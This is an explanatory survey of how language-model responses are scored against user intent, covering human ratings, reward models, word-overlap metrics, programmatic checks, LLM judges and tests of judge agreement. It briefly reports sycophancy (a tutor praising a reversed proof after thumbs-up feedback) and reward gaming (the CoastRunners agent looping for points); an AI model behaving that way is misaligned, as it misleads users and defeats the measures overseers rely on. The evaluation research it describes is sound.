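# Automatic scores for how well a language model serves its user's intent, and models that keep adapting to individual users

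## User intent, human judgement and the scores that stand in for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. After that training, it continues documents well but does not necessarily do what a person asks. Aligning the model with user intent means getting it to do what the person wanted. Developers can ask people to judge how well it does this, but that is slow and expensive, and each new version of the model needs new judgements. So they also use automatic scores, which a program computes without a person judging the particular response. The program may be a simple check, a reward model trained on earlier human preferences, or another language model acting as a judge.

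Developers also train models to raise these scores, which can build a score's flaws into the model. The difficulty grows when a model has to suit one user, and grows further when the model keeps changing as that person uses it.

### What the user wants, and what else might count

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out to make OpenAI's GPT-3 act as its users intend, and called the result InstructGPT. They considered both explicit intentions, such as the instructions in a request, and implicit ones, such as the expectation that the answer will be true and not biased, toxic or otherwise harmful.

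Much of a user's intent is implicit. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, point out that people leave out details to save effort or without noticing. Models often answer under one reading without mentioning the others. In one of the paper's examples, a database request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different query. Users also leave out expectations about form. The expectations from real conversations in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) include a colloquial style for one document and a discussion of cyberbullying extended to 800 words. A deployed assistant can rely only on the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer, according to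 OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for model behaviour.

Suppose a student using a tutoring assistant types "check my proof". The proof is meant to show that if n² is even, then n is even. The student has written "n is even, so n = 2k, so n² = 4k², which is even." The algebra is correct, but it proves the converse, that if n is even, then n² is even.

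The reply "It is wrong" would satisfy the literal instruction, but the student almost certainly also wants to know at least where the argument fails. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from background standards the person might never think to mention. The student's final goal is presumably a correct proof that they understand, and a background standard might be keeping their notation. An assistant that replied with a new proof by another method would be interpreting the request too liberally.

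What the student approves of in the moment may be different again. The student could easily give a thumbs-up to "Nice work, this is clear and correct", but would probably take it back on learning that the argument was reversed. A model that learned from that thumbs-up could become sycophantic, praising or agreeing when correction is called for. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats this as a general problem with inferring preferences from behaviour. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted or give too little weight to the future. They also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, so even a sincere preference can be a poor guide to what they would want with better options.

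Gabriel also distinguishes what a person would want if informed and rational from what is objectively in that person's interest. The student might know that hunting for the error teaches more and still want the answer before midnight. How hard an assistant should encourage the student to find it alone is a matter of judgement. Askell and colleagues say an assistant should attend to a person's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and they accept forms of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

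The company that runs the tutoring service can also limit what the assistant does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a similar case, in which a developer has told the assistant to give hints and never the full solution, and a ninth-grade student orders it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The student's intent is clear, but the prescribed response invites the student to work through the problem together and asks how to begin, because developer instructions outrank user instructions. A score that measured only whether users got what they asked for would mark that response as a failure. The wrong proof is an easier case, since the assistant can point to the first line and ask whether the student may assume it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and the student's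 belief that the proof works is arguably one.

Society's interests also count. If the proof were part of an exam in progress, the rules against cheating would matter even if neither the student nor the developer had mentioned them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. The InstructGPT definition blurs this a little by counting harmlessness among the user's implicit intentions. Someone who asks for abusive text has not implicitly asked for harmless text, so it seems clearer to treat harm to others as a limit on serving the user's intent. When these aims conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training but told the final evaluators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a "better" response meant something slightly different at each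 stage.

### How people judge responses

The simplest method is a rating. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors, called labelers, give each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7. Ratings can show that every response is bad, but one person's 5 may be another person's 4. A pairwise choice avoids this problem because the labeler only picks the better of two responses, but it doesn't show whether either one is good. The labeler picks one even if both miss the student's error.

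A labeler who ranks K responses implicitly compares K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses for each prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. These comparisons are correlated, since they all come from one person's reading of one request. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were separate, their reward model overfitted. It learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

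The most common summary of a comparison between two models is the win rate, the share of pairwise choices in which people prefer one model's response to the other's. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Only GPT-3's responses had improved, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows what the model was compared with.

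None of these judges had written the requests. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors as labelers, asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading may differ from what the user meant. Labelers may also miss mistakes, and one who doesn't notice the reversed argument in the student's proof may well choose the response that praises it.

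### Why raters disagree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random guessing on a two-way choice would produce agreement about half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

Some of the disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls differences "noise" when they come from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and "signal" when they arise because the task draws on people's own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce noise, but signal is worth keeping. The two are not always easy to tell apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that different groups can read an ambiguous sentence differently. Disagreement that looks like noise may then follow a regular pattern that a model could learn.

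Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out which sort is more common. They searched two collections of comparisons, built mostly on real users' requests, for pairs where annotators favoured opposite responses, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, 39% of pairs met this test. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five people rating each response from 1 to 5, 24% did.

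They then sorted samples of the disagreements by hand. Length was the most frequent cause, present in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, requests with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%, and factual mistakes and other errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. The percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other when identifying them. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that most of these disagreements reflected individual taste or an underspecified request, and that relatively few came from annotators' mistakes. Developers who keep only the majority vote therefore lose much of the information they would need to serve a particular person.

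### From choices to a score

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what one cares about. Automatic scores are proxies for human judgement, and a labeler's judgement is itself a proxy for the user's intent, so the measurement can go wrong in two places. Problems are most likely when a system optimises the proxy. Gabriel describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

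Proxies for language can mislead in less obvious ways. Peng (2026), in *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, compared one-sentence requests with requests that spelled out eight aspects of intent, including purpose, audience, quantity and tone. A language model graded the 2,160 responses. In English, responses to the short requests averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality, against 2.90 for responses to the detailed requests written in plain language. Peng attributes the gap to short requests giving the judge few stated constraints to check the response against. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The short requests also ran at a setting that made the output more random, the study had no human ratings, and Peng was partly testing a tool from his own company.

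To turn pairwise choices into a score for each response, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns response A a number r_A and response B a number r_B, and relates them to people's choices by

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose response A, which finds the error in the proof, has a score of 2, and response B, which praises the proof, has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will choose A in 73% of comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices labelers actually made more probable. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the observed choice. In this example, it is 0.31 if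 the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B.

The figure of 73% could describe a population in which everyone leans towards A but wavers, or one in which 73% of people always want A and the other 27% always want B. A single pair of scores fits both, but the difference matters for personalisation because in the second population a model that always gives A fails the same people every time. Reward models can also fail to reflect that people disagree at all. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured a single response about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

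### How developers change a model's behaviour

The least invasive way to change a model's behavior is to change its input. The prompt is the text given to the model to get a response. The context is everything available to the model as it generates that response, which can include the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and stored notes about the user. Adding a line to the context such as "this student prefers hints" can alter the next response, and the line's direct effect ends when someone removes it. Changing the context does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training.

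Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. InstructGPT's first round used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses. Because fine-tuning a whole model for every user would be expensive, developers can freeze the original weights and train a small addition, called an adapter. LoRA, the best-known kind, multiplies two thin tables of numbers and adds the product to a large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. A service could keep one shared model and a separate adapter for each student.

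Preference optimisation fine-tunes a model on judgements of which responses are better, whereas the first round of InstructGPT's training used examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier fine-tuned model, since hard optimisation tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Other methods skip the separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) summarises two of them. Direct Preference Optimization builds the Bradley-Terry formula into the training of the language model itself. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, which is close to what a thumbs-up button collects.

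All of this can happen once, on data that developers collected beforehand, or in rounds, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, with labelers comparing the newest model's responses before the next round of training. With online updating, the deployed system changes repeatedly in response to its interactions, perhaps after every conversation. The change may be a new note in a user's profile or a new set of adapter weights. Developers then have less opportunity to test each version before someone uses it. The model also influences its own training data. If the tutor praises the faulty proof, it receives the student's reaction to praise, but not the reaction the student would have had to a correction.

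A team running that tutoring service would need to know whether a higher score means that more students are getting what they wanted when they asked for a check. It would also need to know whether the model can safely keep learning from the student it is working with, whose reactions give real evidence of intent but also reflect the pleasure of being told that the proof is right.

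## Choosing an automatic score

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "What does a vaccine do? Three bullet points, no jargon, for my grandmother." Here are two possible answers, each 27 words long.

Answer A:

- The jab is a practice run for your defences.
- If the real illness comes, they know what to do.
- Expect to feel a bit achy until tomorrow.

Answer B:

- A vaccine shows your body a harmless antigen of a pathogen.
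- Your body learns how to make immunoglobulins.
- You may have some localised myalgia for a day.

Most people would choose A, but several standard automatic scores would rank B first or rate the two equally. The scores differ in what information they use and in how much of the judgement a developer delegates to them. A developer delegates very little by counting shared words and nearly all of it by asking a language model which answer is better.

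### Similarity to a reference answer

The oldest scores compare a response with a reference, an answer that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how much of the response's wording also occurs in the reference. Its simplest version, BLEU-1, counts single words and penalises responses shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, from a family of scores for summaries, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

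Suppose the reference, also 27 words long, is "A vaccine shows your body a harmless piece of a germ. Your body learns how to fight it. You may have a sore arm for a day." Answer B shares 20 of those words and answer A shares 5, so BLEU-1 is 0.74 for B and 0.19 for A. ROUGE-L is 0.74 for B and 0.15 for A. Both scores are much higher for B because its jargon takes up only a few words, even though the grandmother probably couldn't follow it.

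Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings. A small model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way.

This could give A some credit for "practice run", but both answers would probably be fairly close to the reference because both are about vaccines. All of these scores take almost no computing, and most of the effort goes into writing a reference for every request. They don't take the request as input, so the user's intent affects the score only as far as the reference reflects it.

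That is less of a problem when outputs are short and have a known correct answer. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a warranty complaint and its cause and propose the repair. They compared each proposal with the repair on record and found the two nearly identical in about 80% of the cases they evaluated, but they still added human evaluation.

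Which similarity measure works best depends on the task. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchanges of a flight around San Francisco Bay and had nine language models play the controller. An expert rated 180 of the replies from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each automatic score's ranking of the replies with the expert's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE-L reached 0.34, and TF-IDF similarity, which also compares words but gives more weight to rare ones such as callsigns and radio frequencies, reached 0.38. Embedding similarity reached only 0.09. Ghazanfari and colleagues explain that all controller talk is close in meaning, so embeddings do little to distinguish right instructions from wrong ones. BLEU-1, which also measures word overlap,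 scored even lower, at −0.05, so the result doesn't favour word overlap in general.

Even ROUGE-L was a weak guide to any single reply. Two replies scored 0.39, but the expert gave one full marks and the other 2 out of 5 because it told an aircraft in the air to taxi. ROUGE-L was more useful for ranking the nine models by their average scores, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the expert's grades. It also responded to style. Showing the models a transcript from another flight raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine, but had no clear effect on the overall grades from an LLM judge. These results rest on one flight and one expert, so the exact figures are rough.

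### Checks written as programs

A programmed check takes the response and one explicit instruction and returns pass or fail. If the instruction is "three bullet points", a few lines of code can count the lines that begin with a bullet mark. The check needs no reference, takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. Answers A and B both pass. Three bullets containing only the word "Yes" would also pass, and a good answer could fail because it used dashes when the code counts only dots.

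IFEval, published in 2023, made such checks a standard test. *LIFT* (2026) describes its 541 prompts, each with one to three checkable instructions. The instructions come in 25 types, including length, capitalisation and output format. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains the two usual scores, which are the share of individual instructions a model satisfies and the share of prompts on which it satisfies all of them. IFBench followed in 2025 with 58 new types. It uses different types for testing and training, so that a model can't do well merely by practising the same checks.

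The leading models now score close to perfect on IFEval. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, built a harder test in which the instructions arrive at different points in a conversation of four to ten user turns and must all hold in the final response. If v₁ to v_k are the results of k checks, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

task result = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_k,

so one failure fails the task. To make sure that every task could be solved, the researchers kept one only if a strong model satisfied everything in at least one of eight attempts.

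The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the 1,245 program-checked tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Models released since may do better. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models followed instructions from the opening turn as often as recent ones. But the average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one instruction to 12.5% with three, although models satisfied each single instruction about as often as before. A team that reports only the share of instructions satisfied could therefore miss how rarely users get everything they asked for.

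Programs can check only what shows in the text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling an assistant to read each file individually, since the final answer may look the same whether or not it did. "No jargon" is also hard to check. A list of common words would catch "immunoglobulins", but it might also reject "achy", and it would pass "culture" or "host" in their medical senses. Some instructions apply to only part of a response, such as a word limit on the second bullet. *LIFT* adds checks for these instructions and for what the response must contain.

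### Reward models

A reward model takes the request and the response and returns one number. Developers commonly build one by taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score, and training it on people's choices between responses with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports using 273,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses for one such model. Training takes the most work. After that, an ordinary reward model needs only one pass through the network per response, so it suits jobs such as picking the best of many candidate answers.

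A reward model's score can reflect tone, clarity and other qualities that nobody has to define, but it comes without an explanation. The model might give answer A 1.2 and answer B 1.9, and a developer could not tell from those numbers whether B scored higher because the model took no account of the grandmother or because it gives higher scores to technical detail.

RewardBench 2 is one of the main tests of reward models. It has 1,865 cases, most with one good response and three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). The model must score the good one highest, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, leading models were right in fewer than 40% of the cases that test following precise instructions, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). Overall scores have since become high. A June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B,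 a fairly small reward model, at 84.1 out of 100. The same model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices subtle errors and resists being swayed by polished style (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, 2026).

The same reward model did badly on *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark with 842 instructions and human-verified labels, which tests how well a scorer ranks responses by whether they followed the instructions. The measure there is Kendall's correlation:

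τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The Skywork model averaged 0.133, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. A high place on a general reward-model leaderboard is therefore little reason to trust a model to score responses to requests like "three bullet points, no jargon". Gemini-3-Flash, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.513, or about 76% of pairs. An older judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored only 0.048, so using an LLM judge does not guarantee a better result.

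A reward model can avoid hiding disagreement among raters by giving each response more than one score. *Diffusion Reward Models* proposes a model that draws 32 scores for each response. For helpfulness, rated on a five-point scale, the model's scores fell into separate groups for 63% of the responses that some raters marked high and others low, compared with 38% of the responses on which raters were within a point of each other. This could help a developer notice when an average score suits neither group of users.

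### LLM judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is more flexible because its instructions are in ordinary language. The developer gives it the request, one or two responses, and a description of what to look for. It returns a grade or a choice, often with a short reason. Ghazanfari and colleagues' judge, for example, graded each transmission from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and callsign use. It also received the real controller's reply as an example of a correct response, but the graded response did not have to match it. The judge's overall grades correlated with the expert's at 0.67, far higher than any similarity measure. However, the expert could see the judge's grades while rating, which probably raised the correlation.

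Judging costs more because a large model must read and write text for every verdict. Ghazanfari and colleagues produced 19,440 replies but judged only 4,500 because judging them all would have been too expensive. Comparing systems in pairs costs even more. Grading ten systems takes ten verdicts per request, but comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders to offset a bias towards the first response.

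The judge's choice depends heavily on the developer's question. If the developer provides the full request and asks which answer serves it better, a capable judge would very likely choose A. If the developer asks only which explanation is more precise, the judge could reasonably choose B.

A rubric pins this down by splitting the request into yes-or-no questions. For the vaccine request, a rubric might ask whether the answer:

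- has exactly three bullet points;
- avoids every term that needs medical knowledge;
- explains what a vaccine does, correctly;
- speaks to an older adult without talking down to her.

The request doesn't state the last item, so whoever writes the rubric has to think of it, which is the main drawback of this method. AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts, uses expert-written lists with six to ten items on average. Xu and colleagues started with those lists and had a language model write similar ones for new requests. On the resulting 1,471 tasks, models satisfied 90.6% of the items, but even the best model met every item on only 76.5% of tasks. List length affects the result, so a team can't fairly compare pass rates from a three-item rubric and a fifteen-item one.

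Giving a judge more material does not always help. *Skill-RM* tested a judge that follows a set procedure, in which it looks up the relevant criteria, runs tools where they apply and records evidence before deciding. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, this procedure raised the average score on three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. Pasting the extra material straight into the prompt instead lowered the average to 81.0.

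### Learning the combination from a few human ratings

A team often has some thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without knowing what lay behind them. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, offer a way to find criteria that predict such ratings and to decide how much each should count. It has four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the task description and some rated examples and writes new judges. By default there are 17: ten with a single criterion, five with rubrics, one that learns from examples and one with an automatically tuned prompt.
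2. **Retrieve.** The system searches these judges and a bank of 48 existing metrics, which includes word-overlap scores and reward models, for the 30 that look most relevant.
3. **Regress.** It runs all 30 on the rated responses, keeps the five that best predict the ratings and fits a weight to each.
4. **Report.** It writes up the chosen metrics, their weights and how well they match the ratings.

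The third step uses partial least squares, a form of regression that copes with having almost as many metrics as ratings. Put the metrics' scores, rescaled to a common range, in a table X and the human ratings in a list y. The method looks for the weights w, with total length 1, that make the combined score Xw vary most closely with y:

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1.

The solution gives each metric a weight in proportion to its correlation with the ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. These weights are stable with little data, but two judges that measure nearly the same thing both get full weight, so what they measure counts roughly twice. The system then drops any generated judge with a negative weight, because generated judges are meant to rise with quality.

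Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The figures below are Kendall correlations with human feedback, using Qwen3-32B as the judge model.

| Task | Human feedback | Best existing metric | Single LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Rating, 1–100 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chat helpfulness | Rating, 1–5 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
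| Code suggestions | Accepted or rejected | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Rating, 1–5 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics came first every time, but sometimes by a small margin. Ryan and colleagues report that its largest gain over a single judge was 33.4%, for product descriptions, but the two correlations they list for that task give a gain of about 40%. The uncertainty ranges for AutoMetrics and the single judge overlap on every task except code suggestions, where an existing metric did almost as well as AutoMetrics. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge model, AutoMetrics failed on travel plans, which had only 37 training examples. Its correlation there was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the single judge.

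The method seems to detect real differences in quality. When the researchers deliberately made responses worse, the combined score fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. Performance levelled off at about 80 human ratings, so the method needs only a modest amount of data. With fewer ratings, the system leaves out the existing metrics by default, because some of them will match a small sample by luck. Metrics built with one judge model worked less well with another, so a team that changes judge models should rerun the whole process.

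### When the request has more than one meaning

"For my grandmother" could mean that she will read the answer, or that she is about to have the vaccination and the user wants to know what it will do for someone her age. Answer A suits the first reading but is not much use for the second. A judge can guess which reading is more likely, but even a perfect judge can't tell which one this user meant, because neither the request nor the response contains that information.

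One way round this is to answer both. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list up to five readings of a question, each with its own answer. Their training data contained several accepted answers for each ambiguous question and one for each clear question, so nobody had to write out the readings. The training method matches the model's answers to the accepted ones, adds up how similar the matched pairs are, and calculates a reward from that total:

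- for an ambiguous question, recall = total similarity / number of accepted answers;
- for a clear question, precision = total similarity / number of answers the model gave.

If an ambiguous question has two accepted answers and the model gives three answers that include both, it earns the full reward of 1. If it gives three answers to a clear question and one is right, it earns a third. For database queries, two answers match if they return the same results. For questions about a passage of text, Saparina and Lapata compared answers by word overlap during training because it is quick to compute, and added an LLM judge for the final evaluation.

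On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every accepted answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a model almost 60 times larger that was only prompted to list the readings. On questions about a passage, the trained model scored 61.0% and the best prompted model 50.4%. However, the trained model often offered unnecessary alternatives, and on clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers matched the accepted one. Human annotators found that the stated reading fitted its answer in at least 90% of judgements, so a user could usually see which answer matched what they meant.

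This lets a score measure whether the response covers the plausible meanings, but the user still has to say which meaning was right. For the vaccine request, a short question about whether the grandmother will read the answer would probably be less trouble than two sets of bullet points.

### A procedure for choosing

Xu and colleagues recommend using programs to check format and an LLM judge for everything a program cannot check. When they gave the same responses to three different judges, a model's pass rate changed by 7.1 percentage points on average, enough to make a system look better or worse just because of the choice of judge. The judges still ranked the 14 models in almost the same order. Pass rates are therefore safer for comparing systems scored by the same judge than for measuring how good any one system is.

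For a new task, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what a good response must do, including what users leave unsaid. Where a request has two plausible meanings, decide whether the assistant should ask or cover both, and score it on that.
2. Write a program for each requirement that code can settle, such as length, number of bullets or whether a database query returns the right rows. For instructions about how to do the work, check the record of the assistant's actions.
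3. If the right answer is short and known, compare the response with it, after testing on a sample which similarity measure follows people's ratings.
4. Turn the remaining requirements into yes-or-no questions and give them to one fixed judge.
5. Use a reward model where there are too many responses to judge, and only if it ranks a sample of them much as people do.
6. With 80 or more human ratings, fit weights to the separate scores. With fewer, report the scores separately, because an average can let good style make up for a broken instruction.

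The two vaccine answers tie on bullet count, and the judge has to assess everything else. Answer B fails the question about medical terms, and the developer can see from the record of that failure what to fix.

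## Testing an automatic judge against people

A team that has built a judge for requests like the vaccine question needs people to label some of the same responses to find out whether they agree with its verdicts. Teams most often report the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, but this figure can make a poor judge look good.

### Running the test

1. Sample real requests at random and collect responses from the systems that the judge will have to score. If bad responses are rare, add extra ones and keep a note of how common they are in ordinary use.
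2. Have at least three people label each response separately, with the same instructions as the judge.
3. Work out how far these people agree with one another.
4. Run the judge at least three times on every item. If it compares two answers, run it in both orders.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the people's, overall and for each important kind of request.

The team should use these labels only for the test, not to improve the judge's prompt. Labelers also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed people the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4 when it differed from their own choice, and people were willing to change their choice in 34% of these cases. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but the revised labels are no longer an independent check on the judge.

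Some checks need no human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* presents an open-source library that edits responses and tests whether a judge's scores change as they should. Replacing "jab" with "injection" in the vaccine answer should not affect the score, while replacing "achy until tomorrow" with "achy until next year" should lower it.

### Why 80% agreement may not be good

Suppose the team tests its judge on 100 responses and takes the majority label of its three labelers as the human verdict.

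| | Judge: good | Judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: good | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| People: bad | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The judge and the people agree on 72 + 8 = 80 responses, or 80%. But a program that called every response good would also agree with people 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how often the two would agree by chance. People call 80% of responses good and the judge calls 84% good, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 70.4% of them. Kappa is then

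κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.32.

In other words, the judge gets about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses that it calls good, is 72/80 = 0.9, but its specificity, the share of bad responses that it calls bad, is only 8/20 = 0.4. Youden's J, which adds the two and subtracts one, is 0.3. If the team used this judge to hold back bad medical answers, 12 of the 20 would still reach users, and half of the answers it held back would be good. With only 20 bad responses, the specificity is also uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.22 to 0.61), which is a good reason to add more of them to the test.

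Kappa's weakness is that it depends on the mix of good and bad responses. If 95% of responses were good and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would rise to 87.5% but kappa would fall to 0.19. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. On the original mix, this judge would score 0.60 on PABAK and 0.72 on AC1, but the program that calls everything good would score 0.60 and 0.76. When rare bad responses matter most, sensitivity and specificity are more informative than any single figure.

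Judges that give grades need other measures. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses correlation to test whether the judge ranks answers correctly and mean absolute error to measure how far its grades are from people's. A judge that is always two points too strict can have a perfect correlation and still fail many answers that people would pass. *BenGER* therefore also reports kappa for the pass/fail decision.

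### How well people agree with one another

A judge's kappa of 0.32 with people would be close to human agreement if the labelers' own kappa were 0.35, but far below it if theirs were 0.80. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared LLM judges against human agreement. Three people labeled each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.801. Of 54 LLM judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in the human range. A judge would need much lower agreement to match the labelers in the InstructGPT comparisons, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

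The best-known result of this kind comes from Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Many teams have since used LLM judges because of the reported "over 80% agreement, the same as between humans".

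The 85% does not show that GPT-4 judged better than people. Suppose each labeler picks the more popular answer a little over 89% of the time. Two labelers would then both pick it in about 80% of cases and both pick the other answer in about 1%, so they would agree 81% of the time. A judge that always picked the popular answer would agree with a random labeler 89% of the time without judging any better than the labelers as a group. The alt-test is a fairer comparison. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people about as well as that person does. *BenGER* uses it as the main criterion for whether a judge can replace a human grader.

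The six models in the 2023 study also differed widely in quality, which made many comparisons easy. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and almost 100% of the time when they were far apart. A team comparing two versions of the same assistant would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

### A test of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. They used the human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 JudgeBench items labelled for correctness, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. They compared the judges' verdicts with the labels, repeated most judges' verdicts three to five times, and tested every judge for position and length bias.

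On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points, even for the newest models. This gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. Their raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called ties, whereas their kappa apparently includes them. Without ties, chance agreement would be around 50%, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the study reports about 0.48. With three possible labels and chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 means raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.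 Ties therefore probably account for about half the gap. Reporting kappa is still good advice, but a team should calculate kappa and raw agreement on the same items.

The judges' rankings changed a great deal from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Some of these changes mean little, because all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie within 0.135 of each other and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa also fell from 0.465 to 0.283, so it seems to be much better at predicting what people like than at recognising a correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top on all three benchmarks.

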